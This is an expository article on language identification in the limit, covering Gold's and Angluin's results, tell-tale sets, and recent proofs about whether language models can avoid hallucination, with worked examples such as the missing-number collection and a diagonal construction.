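# Language identification in the limit and whether hallucination-free generation is computable

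## Languages, examples and what it means to succeed in the limit

Language identification in the limit is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A language here is any set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols. The grammatical sentences of English form a language, and so do the even numbers written in digits. A learner receives the strings of an unknown language one at a time and, after each one, guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. Mark Gold formulated the model in 1967. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which families of languages a learner can identify in this way, and few families turned out to be identifiable.

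Since 2024 several research groups have applied the model to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. These programs sometimes produce fluent but false statements, an error known as hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, point out that experiments cannot settle whether a better program could avoid hallucination altogether, since nobody can test every possible input. A proof might settle it, but would need an exact statement of what the program receives, what it has to do and what counts as doing it.

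### The game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the problem as a game between an adversary and a learner. Before play starts, both know a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, called the collection. The collection may be infinite, but it must be countable, which means that every candidate appears at some finite position on the list. For example, the languages that finite automata (machines with a fixed, finite memory) can recognise form a countable collection, because each automaton has a finite description and one can list the descriptions in order of length. A language may appear on the list more than once, under different descriptions.

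The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target language, K, then shows the learner the strings of K one by one. It may use any order, repeat strings, and hold a particular string back for a million steps. But every string of K must appear at some finite step, and no string outside K may appear. An infinite presentation that obeys these two rules is called an enumeration of K. After each string the learner gives an answer, and nobody tells it whether the answer was right. The presenter is called an adversary because the learner's method must work for every target on the list and every order of presentation.

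Each string in an enumeration is a positive example, meaning that it belongs to K. A negative example is a string labelled "not in K", and an ordinary enumeration contains none. The learner cannot conclude that a string is outside K because it has not appeared after ten thousand steps, since it may still appear later. In some versions of the game, the adversary presents a labelled enumeration, which lists every possible string and marks each as in K or not in K. Gold called such a presentation an informant.

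The learner can also make membership queries, which correctly determine whether a given string w belongs to a given candidate, such as L₇. It cannot query whether w is in K because, although K is on the list, the learner is not told which candidate it is.

### Three tasks and one standard of success

In identification, the learner has to give a position at which K appears on the list. In generation, it has to produce a string that belongs to K and that the adversary has not yet shown. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) added a third task, hallucination detection, in which the learner has to judge whether G, the set of strings that some other system can output, lies wholly inside K. At each step, the learner can test finitely many strings to see whether they belong to G.

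In all three tasks, the learner succeeds in the limit if there is a finite step T such that every answer from step T onwards is correct. For identification, a correct answer is a position i with Lᵢ = K. For generation, it is a string in K that has not yet been shown. For detection, it is "does not hallucinate" if G is a subset of K, and "hallucinates" if it is not. T is not fixed in advance and can depend on the target and on the order of the examples. The learner may make any finite number of mistakes before step T.

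The learner also does not have to know when it has reached T. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of all strings of even length. The learner can answer "even length" until it sees a string of odd length, and "all strings" from then on. If K is the even-length language, the learner is right from the first step. If K is the set of all strings, an odd-length string must eventually appear, and the learner is right from that step on. Yet after a million even-length strings it still cannot tell which language K is, because the adversary may be keeping the odd-length ones for later. For the same reason, no number of examples fixed in advance would guarantee a correct answer.

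Gold also defined stricter standards, including one under which the learner has to announce when it has become right. The leniency of success in the limit strengthens impossibility results, because a learner that fails in the limit also fails under any stricter standard. It weakens possibility results, which guarantee that the errors will eventually stop but not when, and that is of limited use to someone who needs to rely on the system by a particular date.

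### The missing-number collection

*Systems That Learn*, a learning theory textbook by Jain, Osherson and colleagues, introduces the game with sets of positive integers instead of sets of sentences. The difference doesn't matter, because a number is a string of digits and the sentences of any language can be numbered. The missing-number collection, which comes from the book's opening example, contains the set of all positive integers and, for each positive integer n, the set of all positive integers except n. Its list might begin: all numbers; all except 1; all except 2; all except 3.

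Suppose K is "all numbers except 5". In identification, the learner must settle on that candidate and stay with it. In generation, it must output numbers that have not yet appeared, and any except 5 will do. In detection, the right verdict depends on G. The system does not hallucinate if G is the set of even numbers, but it does if G is the set of odd numbers, which includes 5. G need not be one of the candidates, and neither of these sets is.

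The table shows one possible start of the game. The first learner always guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. The second always produces the number one above the largest shown so far.

| Step | Number shown | First learner: which language? | Second learner: a new number in K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | all except 1 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
| 2 | 1 | all except 3 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
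| 3 | 4 | all except 3 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
| 4 | 3 | all except 5 (right) | 5 (wrong) |
| 5 | 7 | all except 5 (right) | 8 (right) |
| 6 | 6 | all except 5 (right) | 8 (right) |
| 7 | 8 | all except 5 (right) | 9 (right) |

On this enumeration, T is 4 for the first learner, because 5 will remain the smallest unseen number forever. T is 5 for the second learner, because once it has seen 7, it never again proposes a number below 8. Neither learner sees the table's "right" and "wrong" labels. At steps 3 and 4, the second learner produces the one number that is not in K, but it gets no feedback on these errors or on its correct answers.

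A candidate is consistent if it contains every example shown so far. After step 7, every number from 1 to 8 except 5 has appeared, so the consistent candidates are "all numbers", "all except 5", "all except 9", "all except 10" and so on without end. Further examples will remove "all except 9" and each of its successors in turn, but never "all numbers", because that candidate contains every string the adversary is allowed to show. Jain and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in a learner who has seen every number from 2 to 1000 and feels sure that 1 is missing. The next number can be 1. If the list then continues from 1002 to 2000, the learner may feel equally sure that 1001 is missing, with no better grounds. A labelled enumeration of "all except 5" removes this uncertainty, because the entry "5, not in K" rules out every other candidate.

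### Strings as statements

Karbasi and colleagues connect the game to language models by treating each string as a statement and each candidate language as a possible world, which determines which statements are true. The target K is then the set of all true statements, and a hallucination is an output outside K. The enumeration represents the training text, and the lack of feedback corresponds to pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text without anyone grading its output. In the missing-number collection with 5 missing, "5" is the only false statement. Omissions do not count as hallucinations, so a system that outputs only even numbers never hallucinates, even though it leaves out every odd number in K.

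Xu and colleagues define hallucination differently. They suppose a ground-truth function f that assigns a single correct output f(s) to every input string s, and they train the model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. In one of their examples, the input is the question of whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and the correct output is "Fish." The model hallucinates with respect to f if, however much it is trained, its output still differs from f(s) on at least one input s. A true answer worded differently from f(s) also counts as an error, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game accepts any unseen string of K.

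The two settings overlap. Suppose f takes a statement and returns "true" or "false". If every statement appears in the training pairs, the pairs form a labelled enumeration of the true statements. For the missing-number collection, f would return "false" for 5 and "true" for every other number.

In their definitions, Xu and colleagues treat a trained language model as a total computable function from strings to strings and ignore how it was built. A function is total computable if some program computes it, halting with an answer on every input. Doubling a number is an example. A program that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a whole number whose square equals the input does not compute a total function, because it stops at 3 on input 9 but runs forever on input 10.

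The second term, computably enumerable, describes a set whose members some program can list so that each one turns up eventually, even if the listing never ends. One such set contains the programs that halt when started without any input. A program can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing every program that stops. Each halting program eventually appears, but a program's absence so far doesn't show that it will never halt. Similarly, the learner waiting to see whether 5 will come can't conclude from its absence so far that it never will. Xu and colleagues apply the term to sets of language models. They note that all the models proposed so far run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and therefore all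 belong to one computably enumerable set.

### What the model leaves out

People use language models by giving them prompts, but the basic game has none, and the learner may produce any string of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add prompts in an extension where the adversary may also specify, at each step, the beginning of a string for the learner to complete. Karbasi and colleagues work without prompts and expect their results to hold with them, but leave this to later work. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, the input s already serves as a prompt.

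The game also leaves out probabilities. A real model estimates how likely each continuation is and usually draws its output at random, and one can think of its training text as a sample from some distribution. In the game, the adversary chooses the examples, and each output is either in K or outside it. Karbasi and colleagues concede that this division is an idealisation, since some real statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate. They also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, which no large collection of text from the internet could satisfy. Success in the limit allows only finitely many errors, but the models in use keep producing incorrect strings along with correct ones. Because of this mismatch, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) limits the rate of errors instead of their total number.

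Karbasi and colleagues argue that such simplifications strengthen a negative result, because if detection fails even when every statement is clearly true or false and the training text has no errors, it should be harder still in practice. This argument is persuasive for the simplifications that make the learner's task easier, but the adversary makes it harder. A proof that every learner fails on some ordering of the examples does not show how learners would perform on ordinary text, which nobody has arranged to mislead them. Karbasi and colleagues respond that their results extend to randomly drawn examples, by techniques from earlier work on generation. The adversary strengthens a positive result, because a method that works on the worst ordering also works on the others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who show that correct generation is possible where identification is not, use this to argue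 that generation needs no statistical regularities in the text.

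## Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980: which languages can be identified from positive examples

Gold published "Language Identification in the Limit" in *Information and Control* in 1967. One of his aims was to describe how children acquire language. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) write in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* that a child hears a steady stream of valid sentences and few examples of invalid ones, and that adults rarely point out the child's mistakes. Gold asked which collections of languages a learner in that position can identify. His best-known theorem is that no learner can identify a collection from positive examples if it contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

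The class of all finite languages, on its own, can be identified from positive examples. At each step, the learner can guess exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. If K has forty strings, all forty will have appeared by some finite step, and the guess is right from then on.

Adding a single infinite language L to the list makes every learner fail. Number the strings of L as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The adversary repeats x₁ until the learner guesses the language {x₁}. The learner must eventually make this guess, because x₁ repeated forever is a valid enumeration of {x₁}, which is on the list. The adversary then alternates between x₁ and x₂ until the learner guesses {x₁, x₂}, adds x₃, and continues in the same way. The full infinite sequence contains every string of L and no others, so K is L. But the learner guesses a finite language infinitely many times, so there is no step after which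 all its guesses are right.

The theorem rules out most of the families that linguists and computer scientists care about. Every finite language is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise it, because the automaton can store the list of strings. The set of all strings is also regular, and it is infinite, so no learner can identify the regular languages. The context-free languages, which grammars with nested phrases generate, include all the regular languages and others, such as the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No learner can identify the context-free languages either, because it would still have to succeed on every regular language.

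The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages contain one another, not from how complicated any single language is. A language with a very intricate grammar is trivial to identify if it is the only candidate, because the learner can name it before seeing any examples.

### The adversary's strategy on the missing-number collection

Gold's theorem does not directly cover the missing-number collection, because every candidate in it is infinite. A similar adversary still defeats every learner. Charikar and colleagues give the argument for a version with all the integers, and it also works for the positive integers.

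The adversary holds back 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the learner never guesses "all except 1", the adversary continues forever, K is "all except 1", and the learner has failed. If the learner makes this guess after seeing 9, the adversary shows 1. The examples so far are now the numbers from 1 to 9, which are consistent with "all except 10". So the adversary holds back 10 and shows 11, 12, 13 and so on, waiting for the learner to guess "all except 10". If this happens after 24, the adversary shows 10, holds back 25 and continues from 26.

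If at some stage the learner never makes the guess that the adversary is waiting for, then K is the candidate that lacks the number held back at that stage, and the learner never settles on it. If the learner makes the awaited guess at every stage, then every number held back appears later, so the adversary shows all the positive integers. In that case K is "all numbers", and the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

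Waiting longer before changing its guess does not help the learner. If it guesses "all numbers" unless the smallest unseen number has been missing for a thousand steps, the adversary can force mistakes by holding each number back that long. If the learner doubles its waiting time after every mistake, the adversary doubles its delay too. A learner that waited forever would always guess "all numbers", and would fail whenever a number was missing.

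An adversary who knows a deterministic learner's method can write down in advance the whole sequence of examples that defeats it, because the learner always makes the same guesses when it sees the same examples. Charikar and colleagues allow the learner to be any function of the examples, including functions that no program can compute, so more computing power would not help.

Learners can fail even without a malicious order of presentation. Charikar and colleagues also consider examples drawn independently at random from a probability distribution that gives every string of K some chance of appearing. If a collection is not identifiable in the limit, then for every learner there is a target and a distribution on which the learner fails with probability at least one half. The distribution can be chosen to defeat that particular learner. A learner that knew roughly how often each number should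 appear could treat a long absence as evidence that the number is missing from K, but the game does not provide this information.

### What labels add

Suppose the adversary presents a labelled enumeration instead. The learner can then guess the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Let k be the first position at which K appears. Each earlier candidate differs from K on at least one string. The adversary must present that string at some finite step, and its label then rules the candidate out. There are only k − 1 earlier candidates, so all of them are ruled out after finitely many steps. No label ever rules out K, so the learner guesses k from then on.

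When the missing number in the missing-number collection is 5, this learner guesses "all numbers", the first entry on the list, until it receives the label "5, not in K". It then switches to "all except 5" and never changes its guess again.

A program can follow this rule only if membership in the candidates is decidable, meaning that a single program can answer every membership query about them and always halt. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys what learners can do on lists of this kind. The regular languages and the context-free languages can both be listed this way, so both families can be identified from labelled examples.

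With positive examples only, the rule gets stuck on guesses that are too large. If K is "all except 5", the learner never gives up the guess "all numbers". Moving "all numbers" further down the list does not help, because even at position 100 it would come before infinitely many other candidates, and the learner would get stuck on it whenever K was one of these.

Gold compared the two presentations class by class. The table lists his results, with the smaller classes first.

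| Candidate languages | From positive examples | From labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| All one-string languages | yes | yes |
| All finite languages | yes | yes |
| All finite languages and one infinite regular language | no | yes |
| All regular languages | no | yes |
| All context-free languages | no | yes |
| All context-sensitive languages | no | yes |
| All primitive recursive languages | no | yes |
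| All decidable languages | no | no |
| All computably enumerable languages | no | no |

A context-sensitive grammar may make a rule depend on the neighbouring symbols. A primitive recursive language has a membership test that fixes the number of rounds of every loop before the loop begins, so the test always halts. A decidable language is one with any membership test that always halts. Gold's negative result about learning the decidable languages from labelled examples applies to learners that are programs. Such a learner cannot simply work through a list of membership tests, because any program that lists tests for all the decidable languages also lists some that run forever on certain strings. Gold proved that no other computable method works either.

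He also considered a learner that can choose which strings to ask about, instead of receiving labelled strings in a given order. This does not expand what can be identified in the limit, because a learner without that choice can wait for each string to appear with its label in the enumeration.

Gold also showed that even the computably enumerable languages are identifiable from positive examples if the presenter has to pick the string shown at step t by a primitive recursive rule and the learner may answer with any program that lists the strings of K. The learner goes through the possible rules and guesses the first that reproduces the sequence so far. A wrong rule eventually predicts a string that does not come, so the learner ends up with a rule that generates the entire presentation, and running that rule lists K. This result does not contradict the table, because the sequence that the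 adversary in the missing-number proof would need to defeat this learner does not follow any primitive recursive rule.

### Gold's ways out for children

Children do learn languages, mostly by hearing them, so at least one assumption of the theorem must be false for them. Gold suggested that the possible human languages may form a much narrower class than the existing models of grammar implied. Even if English is context-sensitive, not every context-sensitive language need be a possible mother tongue. Children might also receive negative examples in a form that observers do not recognise as correction. Or the order in which they hear sentences might be restricted, so that the absence of a sentence where it would be expected works as a negative example.

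The first suggestion had the most influence. Many cognitive scientists took the theorem as a mathematical argument that children are born with knowledge specific to language, which narrows the candidates in advance. But the theorem implies only that something narrows the candidates or adds information, not that this something is innate or specific to language. Gold also showed that any finite collection is identifiable from positive examples, and some linguists cited this in favour of theories that allow only finitely many possible human grammars. However, Angluin showed that many infinite collections are identifiable too.

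### Angluin's tell-tale sets

A learner that guesses too small a language will find out, because some string of K outside its guess must eventually appear. A guess strictly larger than K is the dangerous kind. In "Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data" (1980), Angluin worked out when a learner can afford to risk a large guess. A tell-tale set of a candidate L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no candidate strictly smaller than L contains all of T. In symbols, there is no L′ in the collection with

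T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

Once the learner has seen every string in T, K must contain T, so K cannot be one of the candidates strictly inside L. The learner can then guess L without risking the error that positive examples cannot correct, which is guessing a language that strictly contains K. A learner with unlimited computing power can identify a collection from positive examples exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale set.

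In the missing-number collection, no other candidate lies inside "all except 5", so even the empty set is a tell-tale for it. The candidate "all numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in a smaller candidate. If the largest number in the set is 1000, for example, "all except 1001" contains the whole set and is strictly smaller than "all numbers". The collection is unidentifiable because this one candidate lacks a tell-tale.

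Gold's theorem follows in the same way. If every finite language is on the list, then any finite subset of an infinite language L is a candidate strictly smaller than L, so L has no tell-tale. If the collection is finite, every language L in it has a tell-tale. For each candidate strictly inside L, pick one string of L that the candidate lacks, and these strings form a tell-tale.

Tell-tales are sufficient because a learner can always guess the first candidate on the list that is consistent with the examples and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If there is no such candidate yet, it may guess anything. As before, k is the first position of K. After finitely many steps the tell-tale of K has appeared, and K qualifies from then on. It remains to check that each earlier candidate Lⱼ is eventually ruled out.

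If K has a string that Lⱼ lacks, that string will eventually appear and make Lⱼ inconsistent with the examples. Otherwise, K lies strictly inside Lⱼ, so by definition the tell-tale of Lⱼ contains a string outside K. The adversary can never show that string, so Lⱼ never qualifies. After finitely many steps, every earlier candidate is therefore ruled out, and the learner guesses k forever.

For the converse, suppose that some learner identifies the collection, and take any candidate L. Then some finite sequence of strings from L, called a locking sequence, leads the learner to guess L and keep guessing L whatever further strings of L it sees. If there were no such sequence, the adversary could always extend the examples with strings of L that make the learner guess another language. By adding the next unseen string of L after each wrong guess, the adversary would enumerate all of L while the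 learner made infinitely many wrong guesses, contradicting the assumption that the learner identifies L.

The strings in the locking sequence form a tell-tale of L. Suppose a candidate L′ that is a proper subset of L contained them all. The adversary could choose L′ as the target, begin with the locking sequence, and then enumerate L′. Since every string in L′ is also in L, the learner would keep guessing L and never identify L′.

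### When the learner has to be a program

The proof of sufficiency assumes that the learner has access to the tell-tales, so their existence alone is not enough when the learner must be a program. Angluin's theorem for this case applies to lists of languages with decidable membership. It states that a computable learner for the collection exists exactly when there is a program that, given a position i, outputs the members of a tell-tale of Lᵢ. The program must eventually stop adding members, but it need not signal that the tell-tale is complete.

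The learner then works as before, except that at step t it uses only the part of each tell-tale that the program has listed within t steps. Early on it may accept a candidate that is too large, because the string that would have led it to reject that candidate has not been listed yet. But after finitely many steps the program has listed the complete tell-tales of all candidates up to position k, and from then on the same argument applies.

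For some lists with decidable membership, every candidate has a tell-tale but no program can list all the tell-tales. A learner with unlimited computing power succeeds on such a list, although no program can. Even that learner fails on the missing-number collection, because one of the candidates has no tell-tale. Angluin's condition has since reappeared in research on when a generator can cover all of K and when a learner can detect hallucinations.

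### A collection that can be identified

Let Lᵢ be the set of positive multiples of i, so L₁ is all the positive integers, L₂ is the positive even numbers, and so on. Every candidate is infinite, and L₁ strictly contains all of the infinitely many others, just as the set of all numbers does in the missing-number collection.

Here, however, it has the tell-tale {1}, because no other candidate contains 1. In general, {i} is a tell-tale of Lᵢ, because if i is a multiple of j, then so is every multiple of i, and Lⱼ cannot be a proper subset of Lᵢ.

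A simple learner guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. Suppose K is the set of even numbers and the adversary begins with 12, 18 and 10.

| Example | Greatest common divisor so far | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | multiples of 12 (wrong) |
| 18 | 6 | multiples of 6 (wrong) |
| 10 | 2 | multiples of 2 (right) |

Further even numbers leave the guess at 2. The method works for every target Lᵢ. All the examples are multiples of i, so their greatest common divisor is too, and it equals i once i has appeared, if not sooner. Each new guess is a proper divisor of the last, so the first example limits how many times the guess can change. A learner that starts from 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, can change its guess at most three times. A guess can be known to be final only when it is 1.

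This learner is faster than the general one that waits for tell-tales. With {2} as the tell-tale of the even numbers, the general learner would not guess them until 2 had appeared, and the adversary can delay that as long as it likes. But {12, 18, 10} is also a tell-tale of the even numbers, since any candidate that contains all three numbers contains every even number. The greatest common divisor lets this learner recognise whichever tell-tale the adversary completes first.

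### Finite thickness and pattern languages

Finding a tell-tale for every candidate can be laborious, so Angluin also gave a simpler condition that guarantees success. The condition, called finite thickness, holds when each string belongs to only finitely many different candidates. The multiples satisfy it. The number 12, for example, belongs only to the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The missing-number collection fails the condition because 12 belongs to all of its infinitely many candidates except one.

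If a collection has finite thickness and decidable membership, a program can build a tell-tale for each language L in it. The program starts with any string w of L, then compares L with more and more of the other candidates on more and more strings. Whenever a candidate contains everything in the tell-tale so far but looks strictly smaller than L on the strings checked, the program adds a string of L that this candidate lacks. Each addition eliminates at least one candidate that contains w, and finite thickness means there are only finitely many of those, so the additions stop. No candidate strictly inside L can contain the finished tell-tale, because the program would eventually have detected that candidate and added another string.

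A class of languages can be identifiable without having finite thickness. The class of all finite languages lacks it, since any string belongs to infinitely many finite languages, but a learner can identify the class by always guessing the set of strings it has seen so far.

Angluin's main example of finite thickness comes from another 1980 paper, "Finding Patterns Common to a Set of Strings". A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables. Its language contains every string made by replacing the variables with non-empty strings, using the same replacement for every copy of a variable. With 0 and 1 as fixed symbols, the pattern 1x0x yields 1101 if x is 1, and 100000 if x is 00. Because replacements are never empty, a string is at least as long as any pattern that produces it. So only patterns of at most four symbols can produce 1101, and there are finitely many of these if we ignore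 the names of the variables. The pattern languages therefore have finite thickness, and a learner can identify them from positive examples.

Gold's theorem does not apply to the pattern languages because the family lacks most finite languages. A pattern without variables yields one string, and a pattern with a variable yields infinitely many, so no pattern language has exactly two strings. Some pattern languages are not context-free, such as the language of the pattern xx, which consists of every string written twice in a row. The family is nevertheless identifiable, while the family of regular languages is not, even though a machine with fixed memory can recognize each regular language. Identifiability depends on how the candidate languages overlap and has little to do with their complexity in the usual sense.

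Identification in the limit ignores how long each guess takes to compute, and for pattern languages this can be a long time. Angluin showed that deciding whether a given string fits a given pattern is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Shinohara, who had studied pattern languages for practical uses of learning from examples, proved that another class of languages, defined by what he called primitive formal systems, is also identifiable from positive examples. Each system has one base step and one induction step.

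### More guesses and annotated examples

In 2025 and 2026 several groups returned to the problem, partly because language models seem to learn far more than Gold's theorem would suggest. One approach, from Charikar and colleagues, lets the learner make k guesses at each step and requires only that, from some step on, one of them is always right. Two guesses are enough for the missing-number collection. The first is always "all numbers", and the second is "all except" the smallest number not yet seen. If candidates may lack up to two numbers, the learner needs three guesses, plus one more for each additional number they may lack.

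A learner allowed k guesses can succeed exactly when the collection splits into k parts that are each identifiable with a single guess. The missing-number collection splits into two such parts, "all numbers" alone and the rest, so joining two identifiable collections can produce one that is not identifiable. This has no counterpart in ordinary classification, where a learner with k hypotheses can test them on further data and keep the best. Here, further positive examples never rule out "all numbers", so the learner cannot reduce its two guesses to one.

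Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Language Generation and Identification from Partial Enumeration*, relax the requirement differently. Their adversary may leave out some strings of K, and the learner must eventually guess only languages that contain every string in the incomplete presentation and no string outside K. They characterise when this is possible and, in doing so, restate Angluin's condition as a known separation property of topological spaces.

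Another approach gives the learner more information without giving it negative examples. Comments in code and intermediate steps in mathematics, for example, seem to make text easier to learn from. Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, attach to each string a record of the steps by which a machine accepts it. For a finite automaton, the record is the sequence of states it passes through. A learner given these traces can identify the languages of finite automata, of deterministic pushdown automata (which add a stack as memory), and even of Turing machines. However, the traces are very detailed. A Turing machine's trace includes the contents of its memory at every step and can be much longer than the string.

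*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) replaces the machine's states with a small set of colours. Each candidate has its own rule for colouring a string symbol by symbol, and the adversary must show every string of K with the colours that K's rule assigns. This makes Angluin's condition easier to meet, because a strictly smaller candidate L′ may contain the tell-tale of L as long as some string of L′ has different colours under the two rules. For an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to identify every countable collection without tell-tales.

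The same three researchers reduced the annotation further in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026). If all the candidates are infinite, one of two colours at the end of each string is enough. In the missing-number collection, for example, if the language is "all except n", the number n + 1 could be red and every other number blue. If the language is "all numbers", every number is blue. The learner guesses "all numbers" until a red number appears. If that number is 6, it switches to "all except 5".

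The example also depends heavily on the annotator, who knows K and colours the strings by a code that the learner knows too. The red 6 reveals the missing number almost as plainly as a negative label on 5 would. Comments in real programs follow no such code, and they explain one program without regard to a list of alternatives. The researchers address part of this worry by proving that every infinite language can be given a fixed two-colour rule, chosen without knowing which other languages will be on the list, and that these rules work for every countable collection. They also prove that no such scheme with finitely many colours can be a Borel map, a class that includes practically every rule one could write down explicitly. One bit per string is therefore enough information in principle, but nobody could use the universal scheme to annotate an actual text.

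## January 2024: the diagonal proof that every computable language model hallucinates

Gold had proved that no program can identify all the decidable languages, even from labelled examples. In January 2024, Xu and colleagues used the same kind of argument to prove that for every computable language model there is a computable ground-truth function f that the model never fully reproduces, however many correct examples of f it trains on. The theorem is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof that correct generation is possible, because f allows only one correct answer to each input.

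### Training states

The proof needs only a simple description of training. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be a list of all possible input strings. An untrained model starts in state 0, moves to state 1 after receiving the pair (s₀, f(s₀)), moves to state 2 after receiving (s₁, f(s₁)), and so on. Each state is a total computable function, meaning that it halts with an answer on every input, and the training procedure is also a program. Training can use any finite number of pairs, and users get the state the model has reached when training stops.

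The model hallucinates with respect to f if each of its states gives at least one wrong answer. A single state with no wrong answers would count as success, even if training on the next pair introduced an error. This standard is even more lenient than success in the limit, which requires every guess after some step to be right.

### One function against a whole list of models

If some program can list the models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, then by Theorem 1 there is one computable function f with respect to which all these models hallucinate in all their states.

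The first step is to put the states of all the models on a single list. Xu and colleagues use the Cantor pairing function, which turns two whole numbers into one. State j of model i gets the position

k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j.

The proof puts every state of every model in a single list. Untrained model 0 is at position 0, followed by untrained model 1 and then model 0 after one training pair. Next come untrained model 2, model 1 after one pair, and model 0 after two pairs, and the list continues in this pattern. The proof then treats each state as a separate model, labelled r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on.

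The answers of these models form a table with one row for each model and one column for each input. The entry in row k and column i is rₖ(sᵢ), the answer that rₖ gives to sᵢ. The proof defines f to differ from every entry on the diagonal. For instance, f(sₖ) can be the string that comes right after rₖ(sₖ) on the list of strings. Each model rₖ is then wrong on the input sₖ.

Suppose the strings, in order, are a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aaa and so on. Model 0 repeats the last correct output from its training, and outputs b if it has had no training. Model 1 simply repeats its input and never changes. The first three rows and columns look like this, with the diagonal in bold:

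| | Input a | Input b | Input aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ (model 0, untrained) | **b** | b | b |
| r₁ (model 1, untrained) | a | **b** | aa |
| r₂ (model 0 after one pair) | aa | aa | **aa** |
| f | aa | aa | ab |

The string after b is aa, so f(a) = aa and f(b) = aa. The string after aa is ab, so f(aa) = ab. The trained model r₂ happens to be right on the first two inputs but is wrong on the third.

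We can work out f column by column, even though it depends on the answers of models trained on its own values. The formula for k ensures that a model in row k has trained on at most k pairs, and these involve only f(s₀) to f(sₖ₋₁). In the example, r₂ has trained on the pair (a, aa), which the first column had already determined. To find f(sₖ), a program goes through the list of models as far as row k, repeats that row's training, runs the resulting state on sₖ, and takes the next string. Every state halts on every input, so this program always halts and f is computable.

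### Why the list cannot contain every computable model

Each program has a finite description, so the total computable functions are countable, but no program can list them all. If one could, the function f built from its list would also be total computable and would appear in some row m. This is a contradiction, because f differs from row m on the input sₘ. To list these functions, a program would have to determine which programs halt on every input, which no program can do.

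Xu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by first considering only models that a fixed algorithm can prove to halt on every input. A program can list these models by searching through the proofs. The restriction excludes no model proposed so far, because designers build language models to stop, for example after a fixed number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model outputs one at a time). A later restatement, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), skips this step and infers that a program can list all computable language models because there are only countably many. No program can do this if a model can be any total computable function.

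### From one error to infinitely many

One wrong answer among infinitely many inputs would hardly matter in practice. Theorem 2 strengthens the result by making f(sᵢ) differ from the answers of rows 0 through i. Row k is then wrong on every input from sₖ onward, so it can be right on at most k inputs.

With the two models from the table, f(sᵢ) could be the first string on the list that none of rows 0 to i outputs on input sᵢ. On input a, f has to avoid only b, so f(a) = a. This changes the training pair from (a, aa) to (a, a), so r₂ answers a to every input. On input b, both r₀ and r₁ answer b, so f(b) = a. On input aa, the three answers are b, aa and a, so f(aa) = ab. From aa onward, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are wrong on every input.

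This construction needs an unlimited supply of possible answers. If f may return only "true" or "false", it cannot differ from both of two models that disagree on an input. The proof can instead contradict one model at each input and return to every model infinitely often, for example in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, and so on. Each model still makes infinitely many errors, though it may also be right infinitely often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses a construction of this kind, in which f flips a single model's answer each time.

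Theorem 3 extends the result to any single computable model h, including one that nobody can prove to halt. A set containing only h is trivially listable, so by Theorem 2 there is a computable f on which every state of h makes infinitely many errors.

Theorem 3 shows that for every computable model there is some computable function f on which it hallucinates. No single f makes all computable models hallucinate, because a model that computes f without any training makes no errors on it. Theorems 1 and 2 do give one f for many models at once, but only for models on a given list.

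### The missing-number collection again

For the missing-number collection, f returns "true" for the numbers in K and "false" for the rest. A model can avoid hallucinating with respect to the functions in this collection by repeating the label of any number it has seen in training and answering "true" for every other number. If K is "all numbers", this model is right from the start. If K is "all except 5", it is right once it has trained on the pair (5, "false").

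To defeat this model, f must come from outside the collection. The untrained model answers "true" on 1, so f(1) is "false". After training on that pair, the model still answers "true" on 2, so f(2) is also "false". The same happens with every number, so f is "false" everywhere and K is the empty set.

This f is about as simple as a function can be, and a model that always answers "false" reproduces it. That second model fails in turn on the function that is "true" everywhere. So f can be simple, as long as it contradicts what the particular model does on inputs the model has not yet seen. Later replies dispute how much this matters for ordinary questions, and for models that may decline to answer.

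### Orderings

Theorem 4 gives a more concrete family of ground-truth functions, based on linear orders, which arrange strings in a line as a ranking or chronology does. Xu and colleagues show that for every computable model, there is a computable linear order that the model keeps getting wrong.

The proof adds two strings to the order at a time. Before stage n, the order of the first 2n strings is settled, and the model has trained on every comparison between them. The model must then answer whether s₂ₙ₊₁ comes before s₂ₙ. If it answers yes, the order places s₂ₙ first, and if it answers no, s₂ₙ₊₁ goes first. Both new strings go after all the earlier ones.

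Suppose the untrained model answers that b comes before a. The order then begins a, b. If the trained model next answers that ab does not come before aa, the order continues ab, aa. The finished order is the original list with some neighbouring pairs swapped, but the model gets the new pair wrong at every stage. It can learn from training that each later pair follows the earlier ones, but no earlier comparison shows which member of the new pair comes first.

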